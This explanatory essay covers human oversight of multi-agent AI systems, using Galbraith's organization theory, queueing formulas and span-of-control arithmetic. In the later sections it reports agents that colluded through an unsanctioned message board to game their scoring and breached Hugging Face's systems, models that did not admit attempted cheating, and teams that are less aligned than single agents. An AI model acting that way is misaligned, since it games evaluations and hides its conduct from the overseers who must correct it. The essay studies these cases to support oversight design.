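# Human oversight of organizations of AI agents: reducing the load or raising the capacity

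## The overload problem and four ways to answer it

An organization of AI agents is a group of software agents that divide work among themselves while people remain answerable for the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), defines oversight as keeping agent activity visible enough that the responsible people can interpret it and intervene. Oversight becomes difficult when the agents produce more decisions than those people can review. Agents work fast and in parallel, and a company can add more at will, while a person's working day stays the same length. Managers of human organizations faced a version of this problem decades before AI agents existed. In *Organization Design*, the organization theorist Jay Galbraith (1974) set out a short model of how the problem arises and four ways a designer can address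 it.

### Agents, orchestrators and the person in charge

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is such a model inside a software loop in which it plans a step, acts through tools (such as a database query or a payment system), observes the result and repeats. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an agent. When several agents work together, one is often an orchestrator, which divides a task among other agents and assembles their results.

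Such groups are still unevenly spread. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found that few had deliberately connected their agents to one another. The exception was coding tools, where an orchestrator already starts worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. AI companies work at a much larger scale. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, the management writer Tom Davenport (2026) mentions that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem.

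A more ordinary example is the refund department of an online retailer. An orchestrator receives each claim. One agent reads the customer's message and the order, another checks the parcel's tracking record, a third looks for signs of fraud, and a fourth issues the payment. One human supervisor is responsible for all of this work. Most claims fit the department's rules, but some do not, such as when a customer returns half of a set or the courier's record contradicts the customer's photograph. An exception is a situation that the existing rules and plans do not settle. An escalation occurs when an agent passes an exception, or an action it proposes to take, to a person for a decision.

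Suppose the department receives 4,000 claims a day and escalates 3% of them, or 120 cases, and that reviewing one case properly takes six minutes. The oversight load is the human time needed per period to review, at the required depth, everything that needs review. Here it is twelve hours a day. The oversight capacity is the human time available per period for review at that depth. If the supervisor can give six hours a day, the utilization, which is load divided by capacity, is 2. When utilization is above 1, some cases will not get the review they need.

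### Why review falls behind

The load is the number of cases multiplied by the time each one takes, and agents can increase both. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents generating intermediate actions and outputs faster than overseers can meaningfully review them. Each case can also take longer to review, because the material on a single decision can include the agent's written reasoning, the tools it chose, the plan it followed and its exchanges with other components. With several agents, the fault may also lie between them, because one failed to pass on something that another needed and did not ask for. If four agents handled a refund that went out wrong, a supervisor who wants to know why may have to read the records of all four.

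Giving every action the same scrutiny makes the overload worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that if every action gets an equally deep review, the workload grows in proportion to the number of actions, so if reviewers' hours are fixed, the scrutiny per case has to fall. If the refund supervisor reviewed all 4,000 claims in six hours, each would get 5.4 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as approval fatigue, in which users who must click through one permission request after another tend to stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Their position paper draws on users' own reports and older research into automation, so it is better evidence that repeated requests reduce attention than of how much they reduce it.

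Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, state the same comparison in rates. G is the rate at which a system generates decisions that need approval, and H is the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. While G is no larger than H, the reviewer can examine the work itself. As G rises above H, the reviewer has less time for each decision. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, the reviewer has too little time to work out what a decision does and how it could fail. The value of τ depends on the complexity of the decisions, the reviewer's expertise and the available tools. Past this threshold, reviewers rely on substitutes such as a passing automated test. Approval becomes what Romanchuk and Bondar call ritual review, in which nobody has both the authority to approve the decision and the capacity to understand it.

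The argument rests on assumptions that a company could change, chiefly that every decision needs its own sign-off and that nobody owns a whole batch of decisions. It also includes no measurements. The claim of a sharp threshold needs them most, because a reviewer under pressure could examine half of the cases properly and approve the rest without checking, and quality would then decline gradually.

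The number of agents one person supervises, known as the span of control, is a poor guide to that person's workload. Davenport would keep it to "perhaps fewer than ten" agents, but this is an opinion. If each case takes six minutes to review, 200 agents that each escalate one case a week produce 20 hours of review, which fits into one person's week. Ten agents that each escalate a case every fifteen minutes produce four hours of review every hour, enough to occupy four people without a break.

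The retailer could hire more supervisors, but human capacity grows at best in proportion to headcount, while agents can multiply much faster. It could slow the agents down, but it would then lose much of the benefit it bought them for. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can be costly to set up and can undermine the agents' core value, their ability to operate autonomously. The retailer could correct mistakes afterwards, but some actions are irreversible. The remaining option is to choose where to direct limited human attention. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also describes the oversight of many agents as a problem of allocating attention.

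### Attention as the scarce resource

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon. Classical economic theory assumed that decision makers know their options and pick the best one. Simon's Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), defended bounded rationality, a theory that makes far weaker assumptions about what people know and can compute. People with such limits often "satisfice", Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough and takes reasonable effort to find.

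Simon had explained what this meant for organizations in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Information consumes the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost therefore falls on the reader, and Simon used to suggest that friends include their reading time when working out what their newspaper cost them. Simon (1997) still argued in *The future of information systems* that better information systems are those that conserve human attention for the information that matters most to the decision.

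In his paper, Galbraith names Simon's theory of cognitive limits as his guiding influence. He examines how limits on the information each member can process affect the organization as a whole.

### How a hierarchy becomes overloaded

Galbraith starts from task uncertainty, which is the gap between the information the work requires and the information the organization already has. People can plan most of a task if they understand it well beforehand. Otherwise, they learn things along the way that force them to change schedules, priorities and resource allocations. Somebody has to decide on each change while the work is under way, and the change often affects other units, who then need to hear about it. So the more uncertain the task, the more information decision makers must process during the work to reach a given level of performance.

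Organizations have three ordinary ways of coordinating, and they add them one on top of another as uncertainty grows.

1. **Rules.** For situations that a designer can foresee, a rule fixes the response in advance, and the units need not consult each other. In the refund department, "if the tracking record shows a lost parcel, refund the full price" lets the tracking agent and the payment agent do their parts without a discussion. A rule covers only what somebody foresaw.
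2. **Referral up the hierarchy.** Cases without a rule go up to a manager who can see all the units that the decision affects. The half-returned set goes to the supervisor. This works while such cases are rare, but a manager has only so many hours, and as exceptions multiply, the delay between question and answer grows.
3. **Goals.** To relieve the manager, the organization sets targets and leaves the method to the units. The agents may choose between a refund, a replacement and a partial credit, provided that they close claims within two days and keep total payments within a budget. They no longer have to ask about each choice. They do have to ask when they cannot meet a target, and with enough uncertainty that too happens often.

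Rules, referral and goals are enough as long as exceptions don't arise faster than the hierarchy can handle them. When they do, the hierarchy is overloaded and the organization has to change its design. It can either reduce the information it needs to process or increase its capacity to process it. Galbraith gives two strategies for each.

### The four strategies

The simplest way to have fewer exceptions is to demand less, for example by setting later deadlines, allowing larger budgets or stocking more spare parts. Galbraith calls the resulting margin slack resources. Job shops, which make goods to order, quote delivery times long enough to keep the scheduling problem within what they can compute, which is satisficing in Simon's sense. Fewer jobs miss these looser targets. The units also depend less on one another, so the manager has fewer things to consider at once when an exception does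 occur. The drawback is lower performance, in the form of longer waits for customers, larger budgets or capital tied up in stock.

An organization creates self-contained tasks by regrouping its people and resources. Many organizations group people by skill, with all the engineers in one department and all the programmers in another, and each department serves every product or client. Galbraith gives the example of a professional firm with three groups of clients. When these groups share specialists, somebody has to schedule the specialists and decide whose work comes first. Giving each client group its own full set of resources removes the conflict over priorities and the need to process information to resolve it. But the firm loses specialization and economies of scale. If each group has enough work for only a third of a programmer, none of them hires one, and the other professionals write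 their own programs. Self-containment is a matter of degree, so a firm can still share its most expensive or most specialized resources across groups.

The remaining two strategies leave the uncertainty of the work as it is and expand the organization's capacity to deal with it. One is to invest in vertical information systems, the reports, summaries, alerts and decision aids that carry information up to the person who decides. Galbraith argues that once enough exceptions pile up, it is better to make a new plan than to patch the old one case by case. Frequent replanning takes clerks, computers and up-to-date data. A standard data format helps because it conveys more in fewer symbols. The organization has to pay for the people and machines that gather and process the information.

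Giving the person at the top more information more often may overwhelm them, so Galbraith adds that they may also need assistants or computers. Simon's essay says that any such aid reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". Romanchuk and Bondar suspect that automated checks on software often fail in a similar way. Each new check gives the reviewer another signal to rely on but no more time to look at the code.

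Lateral relations move decisions down to where the information already is. Units that share a problem settle it together instead of each referring it upward, and the organization keeps its existing departments. The forms range from a direct conversation between two managers to permanent coordinating posts. Galbraith could cite data that Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch had collected from real firms. Joint decisions take managers' time, and full-time coordinators add salary costs.

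| Strategy | In the refund department |
|---|---|
| Slack | The retailer promises refunds within ten days instead of two and lets agents pay any claim under $40 without asking, and accepts slower service and some undeserved refunds in return. |
| Self-contained units | Each product line gets a complete team of agents with its own fraud check and refund budget, so that no team waits for another, at the price of duplicate tools and less specialized fraud checks. |
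| Vertical information systems | Software puts the order, the tracking record and the point in dispute on one screen, so that the supervisor can decide a case in three minutes instead of six, once the retailer has paid to build it and to check its accuracy. |
| Lateral links | The fraud agent and the payment agent settle doubtful claims between themselves and escalate only when they disagree, which costs extra messages and computing time. |

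Galbraith counts information systems and lateral links as ways to raise capacity, though both can look like cuts in the load. A good summary halves the supervisor's reading time, and a dispute that two agents settle never reaches the supervisor. But the doubtful claims still arise, and someone or something still has to work through them. Information systems and lateral links increase the organization's ability to do that work, while slack and self-contained units prevent some of the problems from occurring.

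### Matching capacity to need

The model implies a balance between the information that a task requires and the capacity to process it. Tushman and Nadler (1978), in *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, made that balance the centre of a general theory. Organizations face different degrees of uncertainty, and Tushman and Nadler hypothesized that an organization is effective when its processing capacity fits its situation. If so, no single structure is best, and a department with routine work would waste money on the processing capacity that a department with uncertain work needs. Crowston, in *Cognitive Science and Organizational Design*, traces this line of thought to earlier work by Simon and colleagues on how organizations decide, but notes that its concepts are very aggregate and permit only very limited conclusions. For example, the theory does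 not specify how many minutes a refund case deserves.

Daft and Lengel's *A Proposed Integration Among Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* later refined this idea by separating uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from equivocality, where people disagree about what the data mean. A better tracking record will settle uncertainty about whether a parcel arrived. But if people disagree about whether a scratched lid makes a pot "defective", more photographs will not help much, and the people involved have to talk until they share an interpretation.

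Galbraith presents the four strategies as exhaustive. Part of that claim is close to arithmetic, since anyone whose load exceeds capacity must lower the load or raise the capacity. The claim that there are exactly two strategies for doing each is a hypothesis. Galbraith also allows for a probable fifth strategy, which is to change the environment instead of the organization, for instance through long-term contracts or coalitions with other firms. The retailer could prevent many disputes by requiring its sellers to use a courier that photographs every delivery. Such moves have costs too, and Galbraith would have a designer compare them with the costs of the other four strategies.

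An organization that picks none of these gets slack anyway, in the form of missed deadlines and overspent budgets. Galbraith argues that the information a task requires and the capacity to process it always come to match, and that slack produces the match if nobody arranges it on purpose. This claim is hard to refute, because any shortfall in performance counts as slack after the fact. It is still a useful warning to designers, because it prompts them to ask which target will be missed.

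In the refund department, 120 cases arrive each day and the supervisor can review 60. If the supervisor keeps to six minutes a case, the queue grows by 60 cases a day, and after ten working days a new case waits another ten for its turn. Customers complain, which alerts the retailer to the problem. If the supervisor instead gives each case three minutes, every refund goes out on time, but the reviews are less thorough. Romanchuk and Bondar observe that the records of an approval process look the same whether or not the reviewer understood the decision, so this form of slack can last a long time before anyone notices.

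## Which lessons from human organizations hold for AI agents

Galbraith developed the four strategies for organizations of people. AI agents draw no salary and have no career to protect, so a strategy that suits a human department may take more or fewer resources with agents, or may not work at all. Reid and colleagues treat management structures for human workers as a reasonable starting point, but leave open whether agents will need their own ways of organizing. Several papers from 2026 agree that agents and people face similar coordination problems, but differ on how far the solutions carry over.

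### The argument from shared problems

Arrieta, He and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD. They argue that any group whose members work toward a goal has to solve the same set of problems, which organization science has spent a century identifying. They call these problems "substrate-neutral", meaning that they do not depend on what the members are made of. But they argue that which solutions are feasible depends on the agents' properties and the circumstances, and is still to be discovered. Galbraith's remedies for overload (slack, self-contained units, information systems and lateral links) are solutions, so the argument supports his account of overload better than it supports the remedies.

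Their evidence is an existing catalogue of 14 kinds of failure, grouped into three categories, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 execution traces (step-by-step logs of what the agents did on a task) from seven software frameworks. Six experts studied 150 traces and built the list of failures from what they saw. Three annotators then applied the list to small batches and revised the definitions until they mostly agreed, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled the full set. On a sample that experts had also labelled, it found 77% of the failures they had marked.

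| Category | Share of failures | Most frequent kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task is complete (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

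Arrieta and colleagues report that these failures sort "almost perfectly" into the universal problems of organizing. Some clearly fit, such as a failure to share information that could also happen between two human departments. In one trace, an agent that handled a phone service knew the required username format but did not tell the supervising agent. The supervising agent did not ask, and the logins kept failing.

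### What sorting failures can show

If many failures had fitted none of the problems, that would have counted against the theory, because it would have suggested that agents face difficulties organization science had missed. But a designer cannot use a good fit to choose between theories, because broad categories can accommodate most failures and a different theory fits the same catalogue. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that autonomous systems need human judgment at certain points, or "anchors", and matches the catalogue's three categories to three of them: the instructions given to each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for calling the work complete.

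The choice of systems also makes the result more likely. Nearly half of the traces (790 of 1,642) come from three frameworks that simulate a software company or an engineering team. One of them, ChatDev, has agents in the roles of CEO, programmer and tester. Systems modelled on companies are likely to have some of the same problems as companies. Other setups produce different lists of failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different people or firms and keep their information private. Some of their failures, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability, have no counterpart among the 14 types of failure, and three of the 14 do not occur in that setup.

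The labels also describe symptoms, which can have several causes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures back to where the error entered and found that each frequent label covered between 4 and 11 distinct origins. "Incorrect verification" included a checker that approved an invented fact, a checker that repeated a wrong decision because it used the same inputs, and a checker that approved a solution to the wrong task after a garbled handoff. Each of these needs a different fix. Some labels may not mark a cause of failure at all. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents running on the model Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs, but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification distinguished the two much better, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The labels may also be inconsistent, because a language model assigned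 most of those in the catalogue, and *MAESTRO* (2026) found that such judges can disagree about the type of failure even with identical inputs and definitions.

Experiments that change how the agents are organized but keep the same model are better evidence. In ChatDev, the agent playing chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the CEO agent's agreement. When Cemri and colleagues gave the CEO agent the final say, the success rate rose by 9.4%. Adding a check of the finished program against the overall objective raised it by 15.6%. So how agents are organized affects the result, as organization theory would predict. But many tasks still failed, and such small changes did not help consistently.

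Organizing AI agents into teams can also make them less aligned. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared the same model working alone and in teams with assigned roles, in simulations of a consultancy and a software team. The teams were more effective but less aligned. An auditor who tests each agent separately could therefore miss misconduct that appears only when the agents work together.

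### Transferring mechanisms one at a time

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) proposes a test, the functional translation criterion, for deciding whether each mechanism from organization theory should carry over to AI agents. The designer first identifies the constraint that makes the mechanism necessary among people. If agents face the same constraint, the designer rebuilds the mechanism in a form that software can enforce. If they don't, the designer drops it. Where the evidence is incomplete, the designer treats the mechanism as a hypothesis to test.

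Zhu finds that human organizations and organizations of AI agents both face limited attention, uncertainty and dependence between tasks. Employment, status, morale and career do not automatically carry over to agents. Hierarchy among people, for example, gives some members rank and also condenses information for those who cannot read everything. Agents don't need rank, but an agent that combines the work of many others can take in only so much text at once, so a large parallel task may still need intermediate agents to condense the results.

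Galbraith's link between uncertainty and information processing passes the test, and Zhu proposes requiring more evidence and deeper review for more uncertain tasks. Zhu has tested a prototype on small samples but has not validated the design at scale, so a mechanism that passes the test is only a promising candidate.

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) expects much of what works in human organizations to work for AI agents. Waites argues that human institutions get reliable results from members who may be untrustworthy by limiting what each member knows and having some members challenge the work of others, and that groups of agents should do the same. In the refund department, for example, one agent would judge a claim and a different agent would pay it.

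Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, is more wary, and calls groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue". Organization theory is relevant because the agents divide and coordinate work, but words such as "team", "manager" and "committee" suggest qualities the agents lack. A human committee brings together people with different experience, and its approval gives a decision legitimacy, whereas a committee of agents may produce several paraphrases of one view. Liu would have managers ignore the titles and ask what information passes from one agent to the next, what gets lost, and who remains accountable.

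*Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) describes how copying a human hierarchy can go wrong. An agent acting as product manager receives an ambiguous request. Because it has no long-term memory of the project, it writes a detailed specification for a feature that nobody wanted. The developer agent builds the feature flawlessly, and the testing agent confirms that it works. Human developers who remembered earlier decisions might have objected at the start. According to the paper, human-like roles are still useful where agents interact with people. A refund supervisor may find "fraud check" and "payment" easy to follow on a screen even if the underlying software is structured differently.

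Liu accepts the INSEAD argument that agents and people share these problems. It is still disputed whether a particular solution works among agents for the same reason it works among people, and what drawbacks it has there.

### Differences that change the price of each strategy

**Copying.** Liu points out that a company can copy, reset and redeploy an agent with little social harm. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) adds that an agent can change roles, for instance from architect to analyst, without retraining. In Galbraith's firm, a client group with only enough work for a third of a programmer went without one. A retailer can run a fraud agent for a product line that needs it only ten minutes a day. Self-contained units should therefore cost less with agents than with employees, though this is an inference, since neither paper estimates the cost of duplication. Copying also doesn't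 lower the cost of what the copies need, such as software licences, and each additional agent with access to the refund budget is another one to control.

Copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of fraudulent claims will both miss a given fraud 1% of the time if their misses are independent, but 10% of the time if they always miss the same frauds. Liu calls this problem "pseudo-diversity" and warns that five agents with the same model, instructions and sources may be less diverse than two with different models and independent evidence.

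Lateral links therefore offer less protection than they seem to, because agreement between the fraud agent and the payment agent may reflect a common error. For the same reason, self-contained units can fail together, though Liu does not draw this conclusion. A flaw in the fraud agent would appear in every product line at once, and the supervisor would face a burst of exceptions instead of a steady flow. Employees share blind spots too, particularly if they trained together, so the difference is one of degree. However, an engineer who finds the flaw in one copy of the agent can correct it in all of them.

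**Speed.** The 150 traces that Cemri and colleagues first studied give an idea of how long people need to read what agents write. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each of the six experts spent over 20 hours on the set. That is at least 8 minutes per trace if every expert read all of them, and at least 48 if they divided the set. Galbraith's information systems needed clerks and computers to produce the information. Agents can produce another report with little effort, so Simon's point about the burden on the reader probably applies even more strongly.

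In *Harder Than the Task*, a study of what AI benchmarks leave out, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) expect faster work to make organizing harder in some cases, because units that depend on each other have to adjust more often. The effect on slack, which is again inferred, is mixed. A paused agent draws no wages, so the retailer doesn't pay for idle time when a deadline is extended, but the customer still waits. A delay in finding an error does more damage when work is faster. At 4,000 claims a day, a faulty rule that goes unnoticed for ten days can affect up to 40,000 claims.

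**Sanctions.** A manager can let two employees settle a dispute and hold them to account later, with sanctions such as a lost bonus or dismissal. Those sanctions do not deter an agent. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the employee's contract with the agent's reward function, the measure of success that a developer specifies when designing or deploying the agent. A refund supervisor can seldom change that measure.

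Agents need oversight even though they have no careers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes an orchestrator that sees what its sub-agents produce, but each sub-agent works from information the orchestrator lacks. Employers have the same problem with employees. Agents can also pursue goals nobody assigned them. Barres and colleagues recount a July 2026 incident in which around 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game how they were scored, and ended up breaching the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

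Technical limits can partly replace sanctions. Zhu separates what an agent can access from what it may authorize, and has software outside the model enforce both. The payment system could block any refund above $40 that lacks a supervisor's approval, whatever the agent's reasoning. This works only while the agent has no way around the limit, such as a shared password. Lateral links between agents therefore need stricter boundaries than those between human colleagues, and designing those boundaries takes more work.

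Human colleagues rely on shared history and informal corrections that nobody writes down. Agents have only the context the system supplies, so each handoff can lose information, which makes lateral links harder to rely on. But Liu notes that software can log every instruction, handoff and tool call. An information system for agents therefore starts with a fuller record than a human office usually keeps, though someone still has to select what the supervisor should read.

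### A rule for weighing the evidence

Research on human organizations covers both supervisors and workers. In an organization of AI agents, the agents replace the workers but the overseer is still a person, so findings on overloaded supervisors should transfer better than findings on subordinates. This is an inference from the differences above. A designer can apply it by asking whether a finding results from the supervisor's limits or the subordinates'.

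Suppose a study finds that reviewers catch fewer errors when they have half as long for each case. The cause is limited human attention, so the finding should also hold for the refund supervisor if the cases are comparable in length and difficulty. Suppose another study finds that employees hide mistakes from strict managers. If they do so because they fear punishment, the finding is weak evidence about agents. Agents might still hide mistakes for other reasons, but only testing them would show whether they do.

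Some findings about human organizations reflect both the needs of the workers and the limits of the manager. A manager of ten people spends part of the week on coaching, pay and disputes, work that agents do not require. A span of control recommended for human teams therefore does not carry over to agents, even if the manager needs about as long to judge a difficult case.

Findings on supervisors can also apply less well to AI agents. An experienced manager knows which employees are careful and notices when one of them hesitates. An agent may write as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, so a supervisor who relies on such signs could do worse with agents than studies of human teams suggest.

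Tests on agents are more direct evidence of how agents behave, but they go out of date. The traces in the failure catalogue come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and models of late 2026 may fail less often or in different ways. Results from simulated agents require even more caution. In Liu's simulation of 8,000 tasks, two ways of organizing several agents were more efficient than a single agent, but the single agent did better in a small set of runs with real models.

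## Measuring the load and the capacity

Utilization is oversight load divided by oversight capacity. To calculate it, a designer counts the items that need review in a day, measures how long a careful review takes, and finds out how many minutes of careful review each reviewer can give.

Suppose the retailer extends its agents from refunds to all of customer service. It now runs 200 agents that each escalate 6 cases a day, and a careful review takes 4 minutes on average. The load is 200 × 6 × 4, or 4,800 minutes a day. Ten reviewers can each spend 300 minutes a day on careful review, with the rest going to meetings, breaks and other work, so the capacity is 3,000 minutes. Utilization is 160%. Each day 1,200 cases arrive and the reviewers finish 750, which adds 450 to the backlog. These numbers are invented, but a company can substitute its own.

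### What to count and how to time it

The unit to count is a decision, such as a payment above a limit or a reply that promises compensation. Counting the text agents write would not work, because a reviewer who tried to read it all would fall behind a single agent. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.

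Counting only escalations understates the load, because an agent does not escalate an exception that it fails to recognize or chooses to conceal. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked models after a test whether they had done anything prohibited. The models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may have been honest misunderstanding, since models that acknowledged an action often described it as allowed. Either way, the retailer also has to check a sample of the cases its agents settled alone. Two such checks per agent per day, at 4 minutes each, would add 1,600 minutes and raise utilization from 160% to 213%. The base case omits these checks to keep the arithmetic simple.

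The time for a review runs from opening the case to recording the decision, including the minute or so that a reviewer needs to recall the background. It should come from a period when the queue is short. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show why with a mathematical model of people who check AI drafts. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it, so a reviewer's time becomes more costly as the queue grows. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost down will then check only the drafts that look riskiest, and will spend less time on each of those. In the model, the reviewer skips any draft whose probability of error is below

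threshold = θ / (κK),

where θ is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. In one worked example, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong would get a check before the change and none after it.

Bartolucci and Vivo derived what a rational reviewer would do without observing real ones. If real reviewers behave at all similarly, measurements of an overloaded team will be misleading. Ten reviewers who rush through all 1,200 cases in their combined 3,000 minutes spend 2.5 minutes on each. An auditor who timed them would calculate a load of 1,200 × 2.5 = 3,000 minutes and a utilization of 100%. Any team that clears its queue by hurrying will look fully used but not overloaded, however many cases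 it receives.

Hours on shift overstate capacity, because people tire and have other duties. Capacity also grows more slowly than the number of reviewers. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates teams of developers and AI agents in which every developer loses some hours to communication for each additional colleague. If each new colleague took three minutes a day from every reviewer, doubling the retailer's team from ten to twenty would raise capacity to 5,400 minutes instead of 6,000.

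### From the load to the span of control

The same numbers give the span of control, the number of agents that one reviewer can oversee:

span = careful minutes per reviewer / (escalations per agent × minutes per escalation)

In the base case this is 300 / (6 × 4), or 12.5 agents. Ten reviewers can therefore oversee 125 of the 200.

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) applies this relationship to human firms. It models management by exception, in which workers solve the problems they know how to solve and refer the rest upward. The number of workers a manager can help depends on how often they need help and how long the help takes. A firm can therefore assign more workers to each manager by teaching workers to solve more problems themselves or by making their questions quicker to answer. With agents, clearer instructions may reduce the 6 escalations,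 and a better summary may reduce the 4 minutes.

Robotics has a similar measure called "fan-out", the number of robots one person can operate at once, which Olsen and Goodrich defined in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They estimate it by adding the time a robot can run unattended to the time the operator spends on it, then dividing the sum by the operator's time. A robot that runs alone for 23 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention has a fan-out of 25 / 2, again 12.5. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), pointed out that this formula overestimates how many drones one person can operate, because it ignores the time a vehicle spends waiting while the operator is busy elsewhere or has lost track of the situation.

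Both formulas assume that an agent takes no human time until it asks for help. In Herbold's simulation, by contrast, developers spend a fixed number of hours per sprint (a work period of set length) monitoring each supervised agent before they review designs and answer escalations. The program rejects any team in which monitoring alone would use up the developers' hours. If each of the retailer's agents took 6 minutes of routine monitoring a day on top of its escalations, the span would fall from 12.5 to 300 / (6 + 24), or 10.

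An auditor should also check which agents a company has left out of the count. Herbold's simulation assumes that three of its eight kinds of agent, including those that review code and look for security flaws, need no monitoring. A company that assumes the same about its own checking agents will calculate a wider span even though the work hasn't changed.

### Why queues form before the reviewers are full

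A utilization of 100% is a poor target because waits become long well before it. Cases do not arrive at even intervals. If three arrive together, the third has to wait for the first two, and the reviewer could not have used a quiet quarter of an hour earlier in the day to start on them. As utilization approaches 100%, the reviewer has less idle time in which to catch up.

For one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

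mean wait = U / (1 − U) × (1 + c²) / 2 × mean review time

U is the utilization, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). If every review takes exactly 4 minutes, c² is 0. If review times follow an exponential distribution, where most are short and a few are very long, c² is 1. The wait includes only the time before a reviewer opens the case.

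Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, uses the corresponding formula for several reviewers who share one queue:

mean wait = P / (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of reviewers (unrelated to the c² above), μ is the number of cases each can finish per minute, λ is the number that arrive per minute from all agents together, and P is the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy. Call centres calculate P with a formula known as Erlang C. With a mean review time of 4 minutes, the two formulas give these average waits:

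| Utilization | One reviewer, review times vary widely | One reviewer, every review takes 4 minutes | Ten reviewers sharing a queue, review times vary widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 min | 2 min | 2 seconds |
| 80% | 16 min | 8 min | 0.8 min |
| 90% | 36 min | 18 min | 2.7 min |
| 95% | 76 min | 38 min | 6.6 min |

Sharing a queue greatly shortens waits because a case waits only when all ten reviewers are busy. This requires that every reviewer can take any case. If each reviewer handles only one type of case, such as fraud or warranty claims, the retailer has ten queues with one reviewer each, and the waits in the second column apply.

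Neither formula works when utilization is above 100%, because the queue keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts. The retailer's utilization is 160%. To lower it to 90%, the retailer could keep its present agents and increase its reviewers from ten to 18, or keep ten reviewers and cut its agents to 112.

Real waits will often be longer than those in the table. The formulas assume that cases arrive independently, but 200 copies of one agent may all have trouble with the same new courier format within an hour. Bartolucci and Vivo note that an approximation by the mathematician John Kingman extends their formula to such bursts by raising the variability term. The formulas also cover only the hours when reviewers are at work. If agents run overnight, a case raised at midnight waits until morning even when utilization is low.

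### How long a case can wait

To judge whether a wait matters, Besanson compares it with the action's reversibility window, the time before undoing the action starts to cost more. In his example, an agent tries to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more. The software suspends the order for up to 600 seconds while it waits for a manager, and cancels it if nobody answers. He argues that the default must be refusal, because an order that goes through when no reviewer is free has had no oversight.

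Besanson tests whether the average wait fits inside the ten-minute window, which is too lenient. With ten reviewers at 95% utilization, the average wait is only 6.6 minutes, but the same model implies that about 24% of cases would wait longer than ten, and the software would refuse them unread. That share falls to about 5% at 90% utilization and 0.3% at 80%. A designer should therefore choose the share of cases that may time out, then calculate the utilization that meets that limit.

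Besanson lists several remedies for waits that exceed the window: more reviewers, a rule that makes agents escalate earlier, a ban on the action, and refusal by default. Escalating earlier is a doubtful remedy for a team that is already busy. It gives the reviewer more time before the action becomes irreversible, but Besanson points out that a stricter trigger produces more escalations, and that waits rise faster and faster as utilization approaches 100%. The company therefore cannot set the trigger without knowing how many reviewers it has.

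### Counting the errors that come back

A review that misses an error can create more work later, when a customer complains and somebody has to reopen the case. Bartolucci and Vivo include this work in the human time that a task takes:

human time per task = review time + (probability that an error escapes × time to repair it)

AI assistance reduces the load on people only if this total is less than the time the task would take without AI. How fast an agent drafts is not part of this condition.

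Suppose that in the base case 5% of reviewed decisions are wrong and each takes 40 minutes to correct. Rework then adds 2 minutes to the average case. The load rises to 7,200 minutes, utilization rises to 240%, and the span falls from 12.5 agents to about 8. These figures apply if the same ten people correct the mistakes. If another department does it, the reviewers' utilization looks healthy while the extra load falls on colleagues outside the calculation, so an auditor should ask who handles complaints.

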